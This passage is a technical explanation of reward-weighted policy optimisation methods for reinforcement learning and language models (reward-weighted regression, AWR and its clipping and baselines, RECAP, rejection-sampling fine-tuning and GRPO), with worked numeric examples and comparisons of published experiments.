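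Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 2 and 1, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. Each round of sampling and fitting doubles the odds of the better answer, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 over three rounds. The expected reward rises from 1.5 to 1.67, 1.80 and 1.89.

The same formula gives the point where training settles in the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9. The first batch has a success rate of 0.2, so the fit ends at 0.2 × 10/9.2, or about 0.217, where the supervised gradient changed sign. Further improvement requires new samples, not more steps on the same batch. Each round of sampling and fitting multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 10/9, so reaching a success rate of 90 per cent takes about 34 rounds, compared with one round when the rewards are 1 and 0. Štrupl and colleagues warn that shifting rewards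 upwards to make them positive causes this slowdown. The section on tapered REINFORCE discusses the effect of a shift on a fixed batch.

For a sequence of decisions, Štrupl and colleagues prove that the full fit changes each action's probability to

π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. For a language model, Q for a token is simply V for the text that includes that token. When we multiply these factors along an answer, all the intermediate values cancel and leave r(y)/V(prompt), the factor in the whole-answer formula.

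An exact fit to whole answers therefore assigns credit to individual tokens without a critic. In the earlier example of a method followed by a calculation, the probability of the right method rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1. Calculations that fail after a good choice of method have zero weight, so they count neither for nor against that choice. With few samples, there may be too few successes to tell which choices were good.

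### Improvement, then projection

A real network may not be able to represent q on every prompt. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) handles this by splitting each round into two operations. The improvement operator replaces the current policy with q, even if no parameter setting can produce q. The projection operator then finds the policy π closest to q that the model can represent, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/π). REINFORCE takes one gradient step towards this projection before recomputing q, while reward-weighted regression completes the projection before recomputing q.

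The improvement step has an exact size. The expected reward of q is E[r²]/J, which equals

J(q) = J(μ) × (1 + Var(r)/J(μ)²)

with the variance taken over samples from μ. For the answers with rewards of 2 and 1, this is 1.5 × (1 + 0.25/2.25), or 1.67, as before. If every sampled output earns the same reward, the variance is zero and nothing improves. Ghosh and colleagues use this to explain why a nearly deterministic policy can stall learning, and why it can help to add a bonus for keeping outputs varied.

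Projection can lose most of the improvement. For example, suppose a model is so limited that it must answer "yes" with the same probability on three equally common prompts. The reward is 1 for "yes" on the first prompt, 0.6 for "no" on each of the other two, and 0 for any other answer. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, its expected reward is 0.367. The target q puts all its probability on the rewarded answers, for an expected reward of 0.733, but the model cannot represent it. The total weight on "no" is 1.2 times the weight on "yes", so the fit gives "no" a probability of 0.545, and the expected reward rises only to 0.370.

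It does rise, however, as the lower bound requires. Repeated rounds lead to a model that always answers "no" and earns 0.4, the best this model can do. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best representable policy is always a fixed point, meaning that the two operations leave it unchanged.

This is no longer true if the trainer raises the rewards to a power to favour the best outputs. Squaring the rewards in the example gives "yes" a weight of 1 and "no" a weight of 0.72. One round then lowers the expected reward to 0.361, and further rounds lead to a model that always answers "yes", with an expected reward of 0.333.

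Ghosh and colleagues saw the same thing in a four-room maze with a policy that had to use the same action probabilities in every position. Higher powers sped up early learning but led to a suboptimal policy. They fixed this either by changing the divergence in the projection to match the power or by gradually lowering the power to 1.

They also show that the current model is not always the best source of samples. If the samples came from the best representable policy, fitting to them with reward weights and no importance ratios would produce that policy directly. This result has no direct use, because drawing those samples requires already having the best policy. But it shows that leaving out the importance ratio can help when the sampling policy is good enough.

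### How many rounds it takes

Štrupl and colleagues gave the first proof that repeated rounds reach the best policy, which does not follow from the guarantee that no round makes the policy worse. They assume strictly positive rewards, an initial policy that gives every action some probability, a policy that can take any form in every state, and exact expectations in place of sample averages.

With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimum eventually shrinks at least geometrically. If the second-best action has a fraction λ of the best action's value, each round eventually multiplies the gap by at most 2λ/(0.9 + 1.1λ), which is 0.69 for λ = 0.5. The proof does not give the number of rounds before this rate applies. With continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joint, convergence can be slower than geometric.

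Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, fill in the missing count. They study the same exact update, allow some rewards to be zero, and prove convergence to the best policy among those that use only actions available to the initial policy. For problems with a single decision and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward is within ε of the best after at most

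min { log((1 − D)/(Dε)) / log E, log(1/D)/ε }

rounds, rounded up. D is the initial probability of choosing a best action, and E is the best reward divided by the second-best. The first expression grows only like log(1/ε), but it becomes very large when the two rewards are nearly equal. The second grows like 1/ε and does not depend on the difference between them.

Scaling the rewards of 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5 gives D = 0.5 and E = 2. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives seven rounds, and direct calculation gives six. If the better answer started with a probability of one in a million, the formula would still give only 27 rounds. This count assumes that each round uses exact averages, but a real trainer would need about a million samples to see that answer once.

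For problems with many steps and a discount factor γ below 1, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed is at most proportional to 1/ε^p. The exponent p depends on γ and on how good the best available action is, in the worst state, under the initial policy. If that action is worth 0.5 and γ = 0.9, p is about 98, so the bound for ε = 0.1 exceeds 10^98 rounds. This is an upper limit on the worst case, and they expect typical problems may need far fewer rounds. By comparison, value iteration, a classical method that repeatedly picks the best action using exact values, needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε).

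A language model that receives one reward for a complete answer fits the single-decision theorem better than the discounted one, because we can treat each answer as one action. But neither convergence proof covers finite batches or neural networks whose parameters affect many prompts at once. The exact update never gives zero probability to an answer with a positive reward. However, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from a batch of 100 samples about 37 per cent of the time, and a perfect fit to such a batch would eliminate that answer permanently.

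### Imitating successes as a trust-region problem

With rewards of 1 and 0, reward-weighted regression is supervised training on successful outputs. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what problem this solves and finds that it belongs to the trust-region family. Trust-region methods maximise an estimate of the improvement, accurate for small changes, while limiting how far the new policy may move. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, measures the movement by a KL divergence. Russo proves that imitating successes solves a trust-region problem exactly, with a different measure, the χ² divergence:

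χ²(π, μ) = E over a from μ of [ (π(a)/μ(a) − 1)² ]

In a problem with several states, the limit applies to an average over the states that successful attempts visit. The data determine the size of the limit, whereas in TRPO the user has to choose it.

For a single decision, the full fit gives π/μ = Q/V, where Q is an action's success rate and V is the average success rate under μ. So π/μ − 1 equals the action's advantage divided by V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the improvement for a given χ² distance is largest when π/μ − 1 is proportional to the advantage, as it is in the full fit.

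The distance is the average of (Q/V − 1)², which equals Var(Q)/V². Russo calls this quantity the action-influence because it measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. The new success rate is the average of Q²/V, or V + Var(Q)/V, so the relative improvement is also Var(Q)/V². In problems with several steps, the relative gain from changing one action at a state equals the action-influence at that state, and the total relative gain in value is at least as large.

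Russo illustrates the method's weakness with a bandit whose two arms succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The initial policy picks each arm half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. Of its successes, 50.5 per cent come from the better arm, so the new policy picks that arm with probability 0.505. The success rate rises to 0.50005, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to 0.505. The action-influence is 0.005²/0.5² = 0.0001, which equals the relative improvement. Each further round multiplies the odds of picking the better arm by about 1.02, so the policy takes about 110 rounds to pick it 90 per cent of the time.

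This kind of failure is easy to notice because a policy that improves little also changes little. A trainer can estimate the change from the two models' probabilities on the successful samples already collected, without generating or grading new ones. Russo acknowledges that how well this diagnostic works in large training runs is an open question.

Progress in the bandit is slow because the same arm sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With an exact answer checker, a given complete answer is either always right or always wrong. If the model starts at a success rate of 0.2, the χ² distance between the original and reward-weighted distributions over complete answers is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and a perfect fit raises the success rate fivefold, to 1. For mathematics problems with a reliable checker, progress is therefore limited more by finite data and the network's ability to generalise than by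 how conservative the update is.

Russo gives one bound for an imperfect fit. For language models, the success rate falls short of the perfect fit's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess supervised loss per answer relative to that fit. An excess of 0.02 therefore keeps the success rate within 0.1 of the perfect fit's, but for a 1,000-token answer this allows an average excess of only 0.00002 per token. Δ is also defined over all successful outputs that μ could produce, so a low loss on the training batch does not show that Δ is small.

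### Return thresholds

Many tasks have graded rewards, and trainers often convert them to successes and failures by keeping only outputs above a threshold. Russo contrasts this with a conversion that preserves the objective, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trainer labels each output a success with probability equal to its reward. The expected success rate then equals the expected reward. Using the reward itself as the weight gives the same expected loss without the extra randomness of the labels.

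A threshold changes the objective to the probability of exceeding the threshold. All the guarantees in this section then apply to that probability and say nothing direct about the average reward. Russo shows that, at each state, the gain in true reward from the thresholded update, divided by the gain from the faithful one, equals

√(influence under the threshold / influence under the true reward) × correlation

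where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two criteria. A threshold can therefore speed up learning by separating the actions more sharply, provided that it still ranks them in roughly the right order.

His example has 100 arms, which the initial policy picks equally often. One special arm has a mean reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 have a mean of 0.5, but their rewards are mostly close to 0 or 1. The table uses a simplified version in which the ordinary arms all have the same reward distribution, Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the special arm has Beta(18, 2).

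| Update | Special arm passes | Ordinary arm passes | New probability of special arm | New mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Weight by reward | – | – | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Keep rewards above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Keep rewards above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives more than twice the gain of weighting by reward. At a threshold of 0.99, the volatile arms pass more often than the reliable one, and the update makes the policy worse than it was at the start. Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs carries this risk whenever the scores depend heavily on chance.

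### Noise in a full fit

A noisy gradient step in REINFORCE is small, and the next batch can correct it. A full fit takes all the sampling error in a batch into the new policy, which then generates the next batch. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted samples would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

N_eff = (Σ r)² / Σ r²

For a large batch of N samples, the effective sample size is approximately N/(1 + Var(r)/J²). The improvement operator multiplies the expected reward by this denominator, so for the same N, a round with a larger expected improvement has a smaller effective sample size.

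| Rewards | Success rate or starting probability of better answer | Effective samples per 100 | Improvement factor of a full fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 1.11 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 1.002 |

In the first row, only the 20 or so correct answers contribute to the fit. In the second row, the fitted probability of the better answer would be about 0.67, with a typical error of 0.04 because the batch will not contain exactly 50 of each answer. The effective sample size is a rough guide because it does not account for differences in how informative the outputs are and how well the network generalises from them.

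In REINFORCE, subtracting a baseline from the rewards changes only the noise, but here it also changes the target of the full fit from μr/J to μ(r − b)/(J − b). Subtracting 9 from rewards of 10 and 9 turns the last row of the table into the first, with a much larger improvement and far fewer effective samples. If all the weights stay non-negative, the baseline changes the path and speed of training but not the fixed points of the repeated procedure, because at a fixed point π = μ and the baseline drops out of the expected gradient. Raising the rewards to a power or applying a threshold to them can change the fixed points as well as the path and speed.

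### Why negative weights break the bound

Subtracting a baseline such as the mean reward gives negative weights to outputs that score below it, which reverses the inequality for those outputs. The terms for those outputs become upper bounds while the others remain lower bounds, so the sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

For example, if three equally likely answers have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the mean is 1.33, and subtracting it gives weights of 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The weighted objective then grows without limit as the probability of the third answer approaches zero, almost regardless of the other two probabilities. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.01 and the second nearly all the rest can have an arbitrarily high objective, yet its expected reward is about 1.02, down from 1.33. Doing better than μ on the supervised objective therefore no longer implies a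 higher expected reward. The first gradient step is still correct, and the problem arises only when training continues on the same samples.

*Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016), an earlier paper by Le Roux, repairs the bound by treating negative weights separately. For these outputs it needs an upper bound on the new probability. If log π is a concave function of the parameters, it lies below its tangent line at the old parameters θ₀, so

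π(y) ≤ μ(y) exp( (θ − θ₀) · s(y) )

where s(y) is the score at θ₀. Multiplying this by a negative weight gives a lower bound, which the trainer can add to the usual one for positive weights. Any baseline is then allowed, and a good choice can both reduce the variance and tighten the bound. In the one-logit example with a baseline of 0.2, the guaranteed reward for a model that always answers correctly rises from 0.52 to 0.62.

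The concavity condition holds for a softmax policy whose logits are linear in the parameters, but generally not for a deep network. Other researchers tighten the bound by reweighting the samples, as the section on demonstrations explains. A more common way to use advantages in a full fit is to weight each sample by an exponential of its advantage, which keeps every weight positive but can change which policy is best.

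## Advantage-weighted regression: putting a value function inside an exponential weight

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives each sample the weight exp(A/β), where A is its advantage and β is a positive number called the temperature. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 above average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that scores 0.1 below gets 0.37. Because every weight is positive, AWR avoids the unbounded objective that results from using signed advantages as weights in a full fit.

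*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) builds the method from two ordinary regressions on stored data. One fits a value function to the observed returns, and the other fits the policy to the stored actions using the exponential weights. The paper compares this method with a reward-weighted regression that also uses exponential weights, exp(R/β) for a return R, whereas the previous section used R itself. Much of the recent literature also uses the name "reward-weighted regression" for the exponential version.

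### Deriving the weight from a KL penalty

The exponential comes from maximising expected reward while penalising distance from the sampling policy μ. For one prompt, the objective is

F(π) = E over y from π of [ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖μ)

where KL(π‖μ) = Σ π log(π/μ). Define a new distribution

q(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The normaliser Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(q/μ) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

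F(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖q)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = q, so q maximizes F. The expected reward of q exceeds that of μ by at least β KL(q‖μ), because F(q) ≥ F(μ).

The trainer then fits the model to q by minimising KL(q‖π), averaged over prompts x. This amounts to maximising

E over x, and over y from μ, of [ exp(r/β) / Z(x) × log π(y|x) ]

Peng and colleagues reach this expression with states in place of prompts and advantages in place of rewards. They drop the normaliser, Z(x), from one line of their derivation to the next without explanation. One practical reason to leave it out is that Z(x) is the average weight over the outputs for x, so estimating it takes several samples from the same state. A robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, although a language model can easily write several answers to one prompt.

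### What the baseline does

Subtracting V(x) from every reward multiplies both the exponential weights and Z(x) by exp(−V(x)/β), so the baseline cancels exactly when the weights are normalised. Peng and colleagues attribute their baseline to a change of objective, from the expected reward J(π) to the expected improvement J(π) − J(μ). But J(μ) does not depend on π, so both objectives lead to the same q. The baseline affects their ideal loss only because that loss omits the normaliser Z(x).

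Dropping the normaliser multiplies each prompt's loss by Z(x). A model flexible enough to match q on every prompt still does so. When prompts share parameters and the model can't fit them all, Z(x) determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the baseline affects these weights by changing Z(x).

Take β = 0.1 and two prompts, each with two answers that μ gives equal probability:

| Prompt | Rewards | Weights exp(r/β) | Weights exp(A/β) | Target q |
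|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 and 0.8 | 8,103 and 2,981 | 1.65 and 0.61 | 73% and 27% |
| Second | 0.2 and 0.1 | 7.4 and 2.7 | 1.65 and 0.61 | 73% and 27% |

Using raw rewards in the exponent gives the first prompt about 1,100 times as much weight as the second, while using advantages weights them equally. The target within each prompt is the same either way.

This matters when a model cannot fit each prompt separately. Suppose it has to answer "yes" with the same probability on every prompt, "yes" is the better answer to the first prompt and the worse answer to the second, and the second is twice as common. The expected reward is 0.4 for always answering "no", 0.367 for always answering "yes", and 0.383 for a model that starts at 50 per cent "yes". One full fit with raw exponential weights raises "yes" to 73 per cent and lowers the expected reward to 0.376. With advantages, the fit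 lowers "yes" to 42 per cent and raises the expected reward to 0.386. The lower bound from the previous section does not prevent the drop under raw weights, because with those weights it guarantees an increase in the average of exp(r/β), not of r.

The baseline also reduces noise here. If the two prompts are equally common, 100 samples have an effective sample size of about 41 with raw weights and 82 with advantages.

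The prompts count equally in this example only because their rewards have the same spread. With right-or-wrong rewards, the baseline can create an imbalance. For example, two one-logit prompts might have success rates p of 0.2 and 0.8, with β = 0.25. On fresh samples, each prompt's expected first gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in weight between a right and a wrong answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both prompts.

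| Weight | Difference at p = 0.2 | Difference at p = 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r/β) | 53.6 | 53.6 | 1 |
| exp(A/β) | 24.1 | 2.2 | 11 |
| exp(r/β)/Z, or exp(A/β)/Z | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The exponential of a 0/1 reward is the reward rescaled and shifted, so raw weights give the policy gradient times a constant. Subtracting the success rate p in the exponent multiplies each prompt's gradient by exp(−p/β), so the difficult prompt is weighted 11 times as heavily as the easy one. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged in REINFORCE, but here it changes the objective.

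The difference fades when the temperature β is high. If the advantages are small compared with β, exp(A/β) is close to 1 + A/β. On fresh samples from the current policy, the 1 adds zero to the expected gradient, and the A/β term gives the policy gradient divided by β.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, avoid the normaliser by comparing answers in pairs. For two answers to one prompt, the definition of q implies

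log[ q(y₁)/q(y₂) ] = log[ μ(y₁)/μ(y₂) ] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

which contains neither Z nor any baseline. They penalise the squared violation of this condition over all pairs in a group of answers. The first gradient step, starting from π = μ, turns out to be REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, up to a constant factor. So two losses with the same ideal solution q can start in different directions: the pairwise loss starts with linear advantages, and AWR with exponential ones.

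### Sampled returns and a preference for risk

In REINFORCE, replacing a noisy return with its expected value reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Inside an exponential weight, the same replacement also lowers the average weight, because the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average whenever the return varies.

Suppose β = 0.25 and the model chooses a sure reward of 0.5 half the time and, the other half, a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The sure reward is better on average, but its weight is only e² = 7.4. The gamble's weight is e⁴ = 54.6 when it pays and 1 when it does not, which averages 22.4. After a full fit to sampled returns, the model therefore chooses the gamble 75 per cent of the time. The expected reward falls from 0.45 to 0.425, and further rounds converge on the gamble.

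With a critic that gives the exact expected returns, the sure reward gets a weight of 7.4 and the gamble gets e^1.6 = 5.0. The fitted policy then chooses the sure reward 60 per cent of the time, and the expected reward rises to 0.46. The critic has to estimate the value of each action, because subtracting only the state's value from the sampled returns would multiply both actions' weights by the same factor and leave the fitted policy unchanged.

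More samples do not remove this preference for risk, because it is part of the objective. With sampled returns, repeated fitting in a single state maximises the average of exp(R/β). By this measure, the gamble scores the same as a sure reward of 0.78. Sampled returns rank these two actions correctly only if β is above about 1.23. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 in all their experiments, though the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the returns.

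Advantage-Weighted Regression acknowledges a bias of this kind in its appendix. Its stored data come from a mixture of past policies, and using a single observed return in place of the average over those policies biases the exponentiated advantage. The paper reports that this works well in practice. The same bias arises even with a single policy if the return after the action is random.

Whether it does harm depends on whether the model controls the randomness. If the gamble's 40 per cent chance of success depends on tokens that the model has yet to write, the same fit also improves those tokens. The exact fit raises the success rate to 97 per cent, which makes the gamble the right choice. If the chance depends on a user's reply, a tool or an erratic grader, it stays at 40 per cent. Risk is therefore not a problem at the level of whole answers when a language model receives an exact, repeatable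 score for each complete answer.

If the grader's error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exponential weight favours an answer as though its reward were higher by σ²/(2β). With β = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this bonus is 0.2. The bonus cancels if every answer to a prompt has the same amount of noise, but otherwise the model learns to write answers that the grader scores inconsistently. Averaging four independent grades before taking the exponential reduces the bonus to 0.05.

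The exponential magnifies errors in a learned action value. At β = 0.05, overestimating an action's value by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 7.4. An error in the state's value V is less serious because it scales the weights of all actions in that state equally, which does not change the target.

### Clipping the weights

Exponential weights can become so large that a few samples dominate a batch. If the advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation β, the effective sample size is 37 per cent of the batch. With a standard deviation of 2β, it is about 2 per cent.

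Peng and colleagues therefore cap every weight at 20. At their temperature of 0.05, an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap. Actions with advantages of 0.2 and 0.4 would have weights of 55 and 2,981 without the cap, but both get a weight of 20 with it. The capped method no longer maximises reward under a KL penalty and instead fits a target that treats all sufficiently good actions as equally good.

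The cap also makes the baseline affect the target within a state. In the example with β = 0.1, the raw weights for the prompt with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 are both far above 20. Clipping makes them equal, so they no longer show which answer is better. It doesn't change the advantage-based weights, 1.65 and 0.61. But an inaccurate value function can distort the target by moving weights above or below the cap.

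Clipping can also reduce the preference for risk. Applied to the raw weights, a cap of 20 lowers the gamble's average weight from 22.4 to 8.6, which is still above the sure reward's 7.4. A cap of 10 lowers it to 4.6, so the sure reward then has the larger weight. The right cap depends on the reward distribution, so clipping is not a reliable substitute for estimating the expected return.

### Experiments on simulated robots

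Peng and colleagues tested AWR on standard simulated control tasks, mostly ones in which robots learn to walk or run. In each iteration, the agent collected about 2,000 new samples and added them to a store of the most recent 50,000. It then took 200 gradient steps on the value function and 1,000 on the policy. The table compares the average final returns over five runs for AWR, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data through a learned action-value function.

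| Task | Exponential reward weights | AWR | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 1,161 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 4,920 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 1,391 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 695 | 8,048 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 229 | 121 | – |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 2,617 | 5,805 |

AWR beat the version with exponential reward weights by a wide margin on every task except LunarLander. But the baseline is not the only difference between the two methods, since AWR also reuses samples from earlier policies and estimates returns with TD(λ), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions much as GAE does.

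Peng and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Reusing old samples and subtracting the baseline mattered most, while replacing TD(λ) with plain sampled returns still gave competitive results on some tasks. They suspect that training only on the latest batch led to overfitting. Their test of the baseline supports using one with unnormalised weights, but it does not show whether the benefit came from balancing the states, reducing noise or preserving useful differences between weights that the cap would otherwise remove.

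In experiments with stores of 5,000 to 500,000 samples, small stores could make training unstable and large ones slowed it down. The KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the mixture of policies in the store, and this mixture changes more slowly when the store is larger.

The version with exponential reward weights had mixed results on harder tasks that required simulated characters to copy recorded motions. Its normalised return on a humanoid cartwheel was 0.03, against 0.78 for AWR, but both methods scored 0.86 on a dog's trot. It therefore matched AWR on at least one of these tasks without a baseline, old samples or TD(λ).

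Three related methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. MARWIL, an earlier method for imitating recorded behaviour, estimates returns by Monte Carlo sampling like AWR, according to *AWAC* (2020). AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) uses the same exponential weight as AWR and also drops the normaliser, but it computes advantages from a learned action-value function for the current policy. According to Peng and colleagues, MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation) also learns an action-value function, then improves the policy by supervised regression with a limit on how much the policy can change.

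*AWAC* compares some of these methods on HalfCheetah, starting from 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts. AWR and MARWIL learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a bootstrapped action-value function, which *AWAC* attributes to the bootstrapped methods' more efficient reuse of old data. Replacing sampled returns with expected ones should also reduce the preference for risk. This experiment is a poor test of that effect because most of the randomness in such a simulator comes from the policy's own later actions.

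### Use in language models

Exponential weights showed no clear advantage in an early comparison on language models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. A classifier or rule-based checker scored each sentence or line of the training data.

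"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared ordinary training with five alternatives, including AWR, exponential reward weights and conditional training. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, and the trained model then generates text after a "good" marker. All five alternatives reduced unwanted content. On the toxicity task, the average score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Only filtering scored better than conditional training on any task, and only on the code task. AWR scored worse than conditional training on all three tasks.

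The structure of their AWR loss suggests one reason. A value function attached to the language model predicts the sentence's score at every token, and the token's advantage is the actual score minus this prediction. Once a sentence contains an insult, an accurate value function predicts a low score, so the tokens after the insult have an advantage near zero and a weight near 1, and the model learns to imitate them almost as it would in unweighted fine-tuning. Exponential reward weights would have reduced the weight of the whole sentence. In theory this difference affects only how much each context counts, but a small model has limited capacity, and learning to continue toxic text uses some of it. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

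More recent work restores the normaliser. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a small model on several responses to each prompt and weights response i by

w_i = exp(A_i/τ) / Σ exp(A_j/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the group. Subtracting the group mean has no effect on these weights. Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would have an effect: it would give each prompt its own temperature.

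These weights add up to 1 for every prompt, even if all the responses are wrong. Four wrong responses would each have a weight of 0.25, and the model would learn to imitate them. REINFORCE with a mean baseline would give them zero weight. To counteract the imitation of wrong responses, the method adds a separate penalty term that grows with the probability of their tokens, so the result no longer follows from the KL-penalised problem alone.

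*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) has a similar name to advantage-weighted regression, but it is a policy gradient method, and its derivation does not use the exponential weight. It trains image-generating diffusion models with linear, signed advantages, so it pushes the model away from below-average samples.

### Conditioning on the advantage

Robotics researchers have recently tried conditioning the policy on the advantage instead of weighting the loss. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a method for training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A value function predicts how many steps remain until the task is complete. The trainer then labels each recorded action by whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and the policy learns from all the actions with the label as an extra input. At run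 time, the robot always receives the text "Advantage: positive".

By Bayes' rule, a policy conditioned on the positive label has the ideal target

μ(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

Discarding every action with a negative label and imitating the rest gives the same target. Any benefit over filtering must therefore come from what the network learns from the actions that filtering would discard, such as how objects move, or from how it generalises. Amin and colleagues rejected AWR for a similar reason, arguing that it ignores or heavily down-weights much of the data.

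Conditioning on sampled returns can therefore favour risky actions, as the return thresholds in the previous section did. In the choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble, the policy picks the sure reward 71 per cent of the time when the advantage threshold is 0. With a threshold of 0.1, only winning gambles pass, so the policy always gambles.

RECAP more than doubled tasks completed per hour on folding varied laundry and making espresso, compared with the model before it trained on data from its own attempts. It also roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues trained AWR and a version of PPO on the same robot data. AWR achieved a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, and both AWR and PPO completed far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP.

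The temperature may partly explain AWR's slowness. The value function measures time as a fraction of the longest episode, so an action that saves 1 per cent of that time has an advantage of 0.01. At β = 0.1 its weight would be only 1.11, compared with 1 for an average action, whereas a threshold can keep the better action and discard the average one.

The comparison is an imperfect test of weighting against conditioning. The AWR run started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels, while RECAP's model had learned to use them from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The comparison also covered only one task and was run by the company that developed RECAP. Korbak and colleagues likewise found that labelling the data worked better than weighting it, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

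Outside tests are still scarce. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP, because the official code was not available. Both used the same base model, number of training steps and amount of recovery data. But RECAP learned from the robot's ordinary attempts, while the new method learned from deliberately induced failures followed by corrections. Because the data differed as well as the method, *RePO-VLA* does not claim that either method dominates.

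## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO: weights computed from a group of answers

AWR computes its weights with a learned value function. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO instead compute them from a group of answers to the same prompt. When rewards are 1 or 0, training maximises a function of the success rate p, and which function depends on how the method combines the group's rewards.

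### Two ways to weight a group

Both methods begin by sampling M answers to each prompt from the current model and checking them. Let K be the number of correct answers.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and takes a supervised step on the rest. In the version Davis and Recht analyse, the trainer averages the scores of the K correct answers to a prompt, and skips the prompt if none are correct.

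GRPO keeps all M answers and gives answer i the weight

(r_i − K/M) / √( (K/M)(1 − K/M) )

In GRPO, each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The trainer then averages weight times score over the M answers. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the answers have the same reward, every weight is zero, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

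Several methods are closely related to rejection sampling. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) as a loop that samples several answers per prompt, keeps the best and fine-tunes the current model on them. STaR, an earlier method, retrains the original model in every round. It generates one answer per prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For difficult problems, it can include the correct answer in the prompt and ask for the reasoning. *BRiTE* (2025) traces these methods and ReST-EM to a form of expectation-maximization that uses rejection sampling to find the reasoning behind correct answers.

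STaR's greedy and hinted answers are not random samples from the policy, so even its first gradient step is not a policy gradient step. The results below assume fresh random samples and a single gradient step. If the trainer instead fits the model fully to the correct answers, the guarantees for reward-weighted regression apply.

### From weights to an objective

Davis and Recht consider any weight that depends only on whether the answer is correct and how many of the other M − 1 answers are correct. If s of the others are correct, the weight is b_s for a correct answer and a_s for a wrong one.

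Over all correct answers, the sum of π times the score is ∇p. Over all wrong answers it is ∇(1 − p), or −∇p. Since the model samples its answers independently, fixing s does not change these sums. For a given s, the expected weight times score is therefore

b_s ∇p − a_s ∇p = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

If P(s) is the binomial probability that s of the other answers are correct, averaging over s gives an expected update of h′(p) ∇p, where

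h′(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) P(s)

By the chain rule, h′(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p), where h is the function whose derivative is this sum. Training therefore performs gradient ascent on h, which increases with p as long as correct answers have larger weights than wrong ones. The derivative h′(p) is the prompt's weight in the overall update.

The leave-one-out baseline is harmless in this formula because it subtracts the same number from a_s and b_s, so their difference stays at 1. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the group is not, because it changes the difference by different amounts on easy and difficult prompts.

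Averaging over the correct answers is equivalent to a weight of M/(s + 1) for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum then simplifies to

h′(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p

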